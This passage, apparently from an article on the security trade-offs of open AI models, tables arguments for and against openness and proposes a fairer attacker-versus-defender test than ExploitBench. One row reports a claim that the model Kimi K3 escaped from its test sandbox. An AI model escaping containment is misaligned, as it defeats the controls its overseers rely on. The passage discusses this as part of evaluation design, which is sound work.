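| Open models can escape from tests, as MacCarthy says Kimi K3 did | Limits | Containment | Whether the model was unusually able or the sandbox was weak |
| Defenders can keep sensitive data in-house | Openness | Containment, by the user | Whether the user's own systems are secure |
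| Open models strengthen defence | Openness | Evaluation of skill, and cases such as Hugging Face's | Whether attackers gain more |
| Anyone may lawfully study, change and sell the model | Openness | The licence alone | What the model does, and whether anyone has checked it |

Both sides need to know whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release, and none of the tests of GLM-5.2 measured that. ExploitBench, for example, gives points for building attacks but not for repairing the flaw. A fairer test would give the same model to one team attacking a realistic network and another defending it, then compare each team's results with those of a team doing the same job without it. It would also have to count the time ordinary organisations take to install a fix, because Papadatos's objection is that attackers move faster than defenders.
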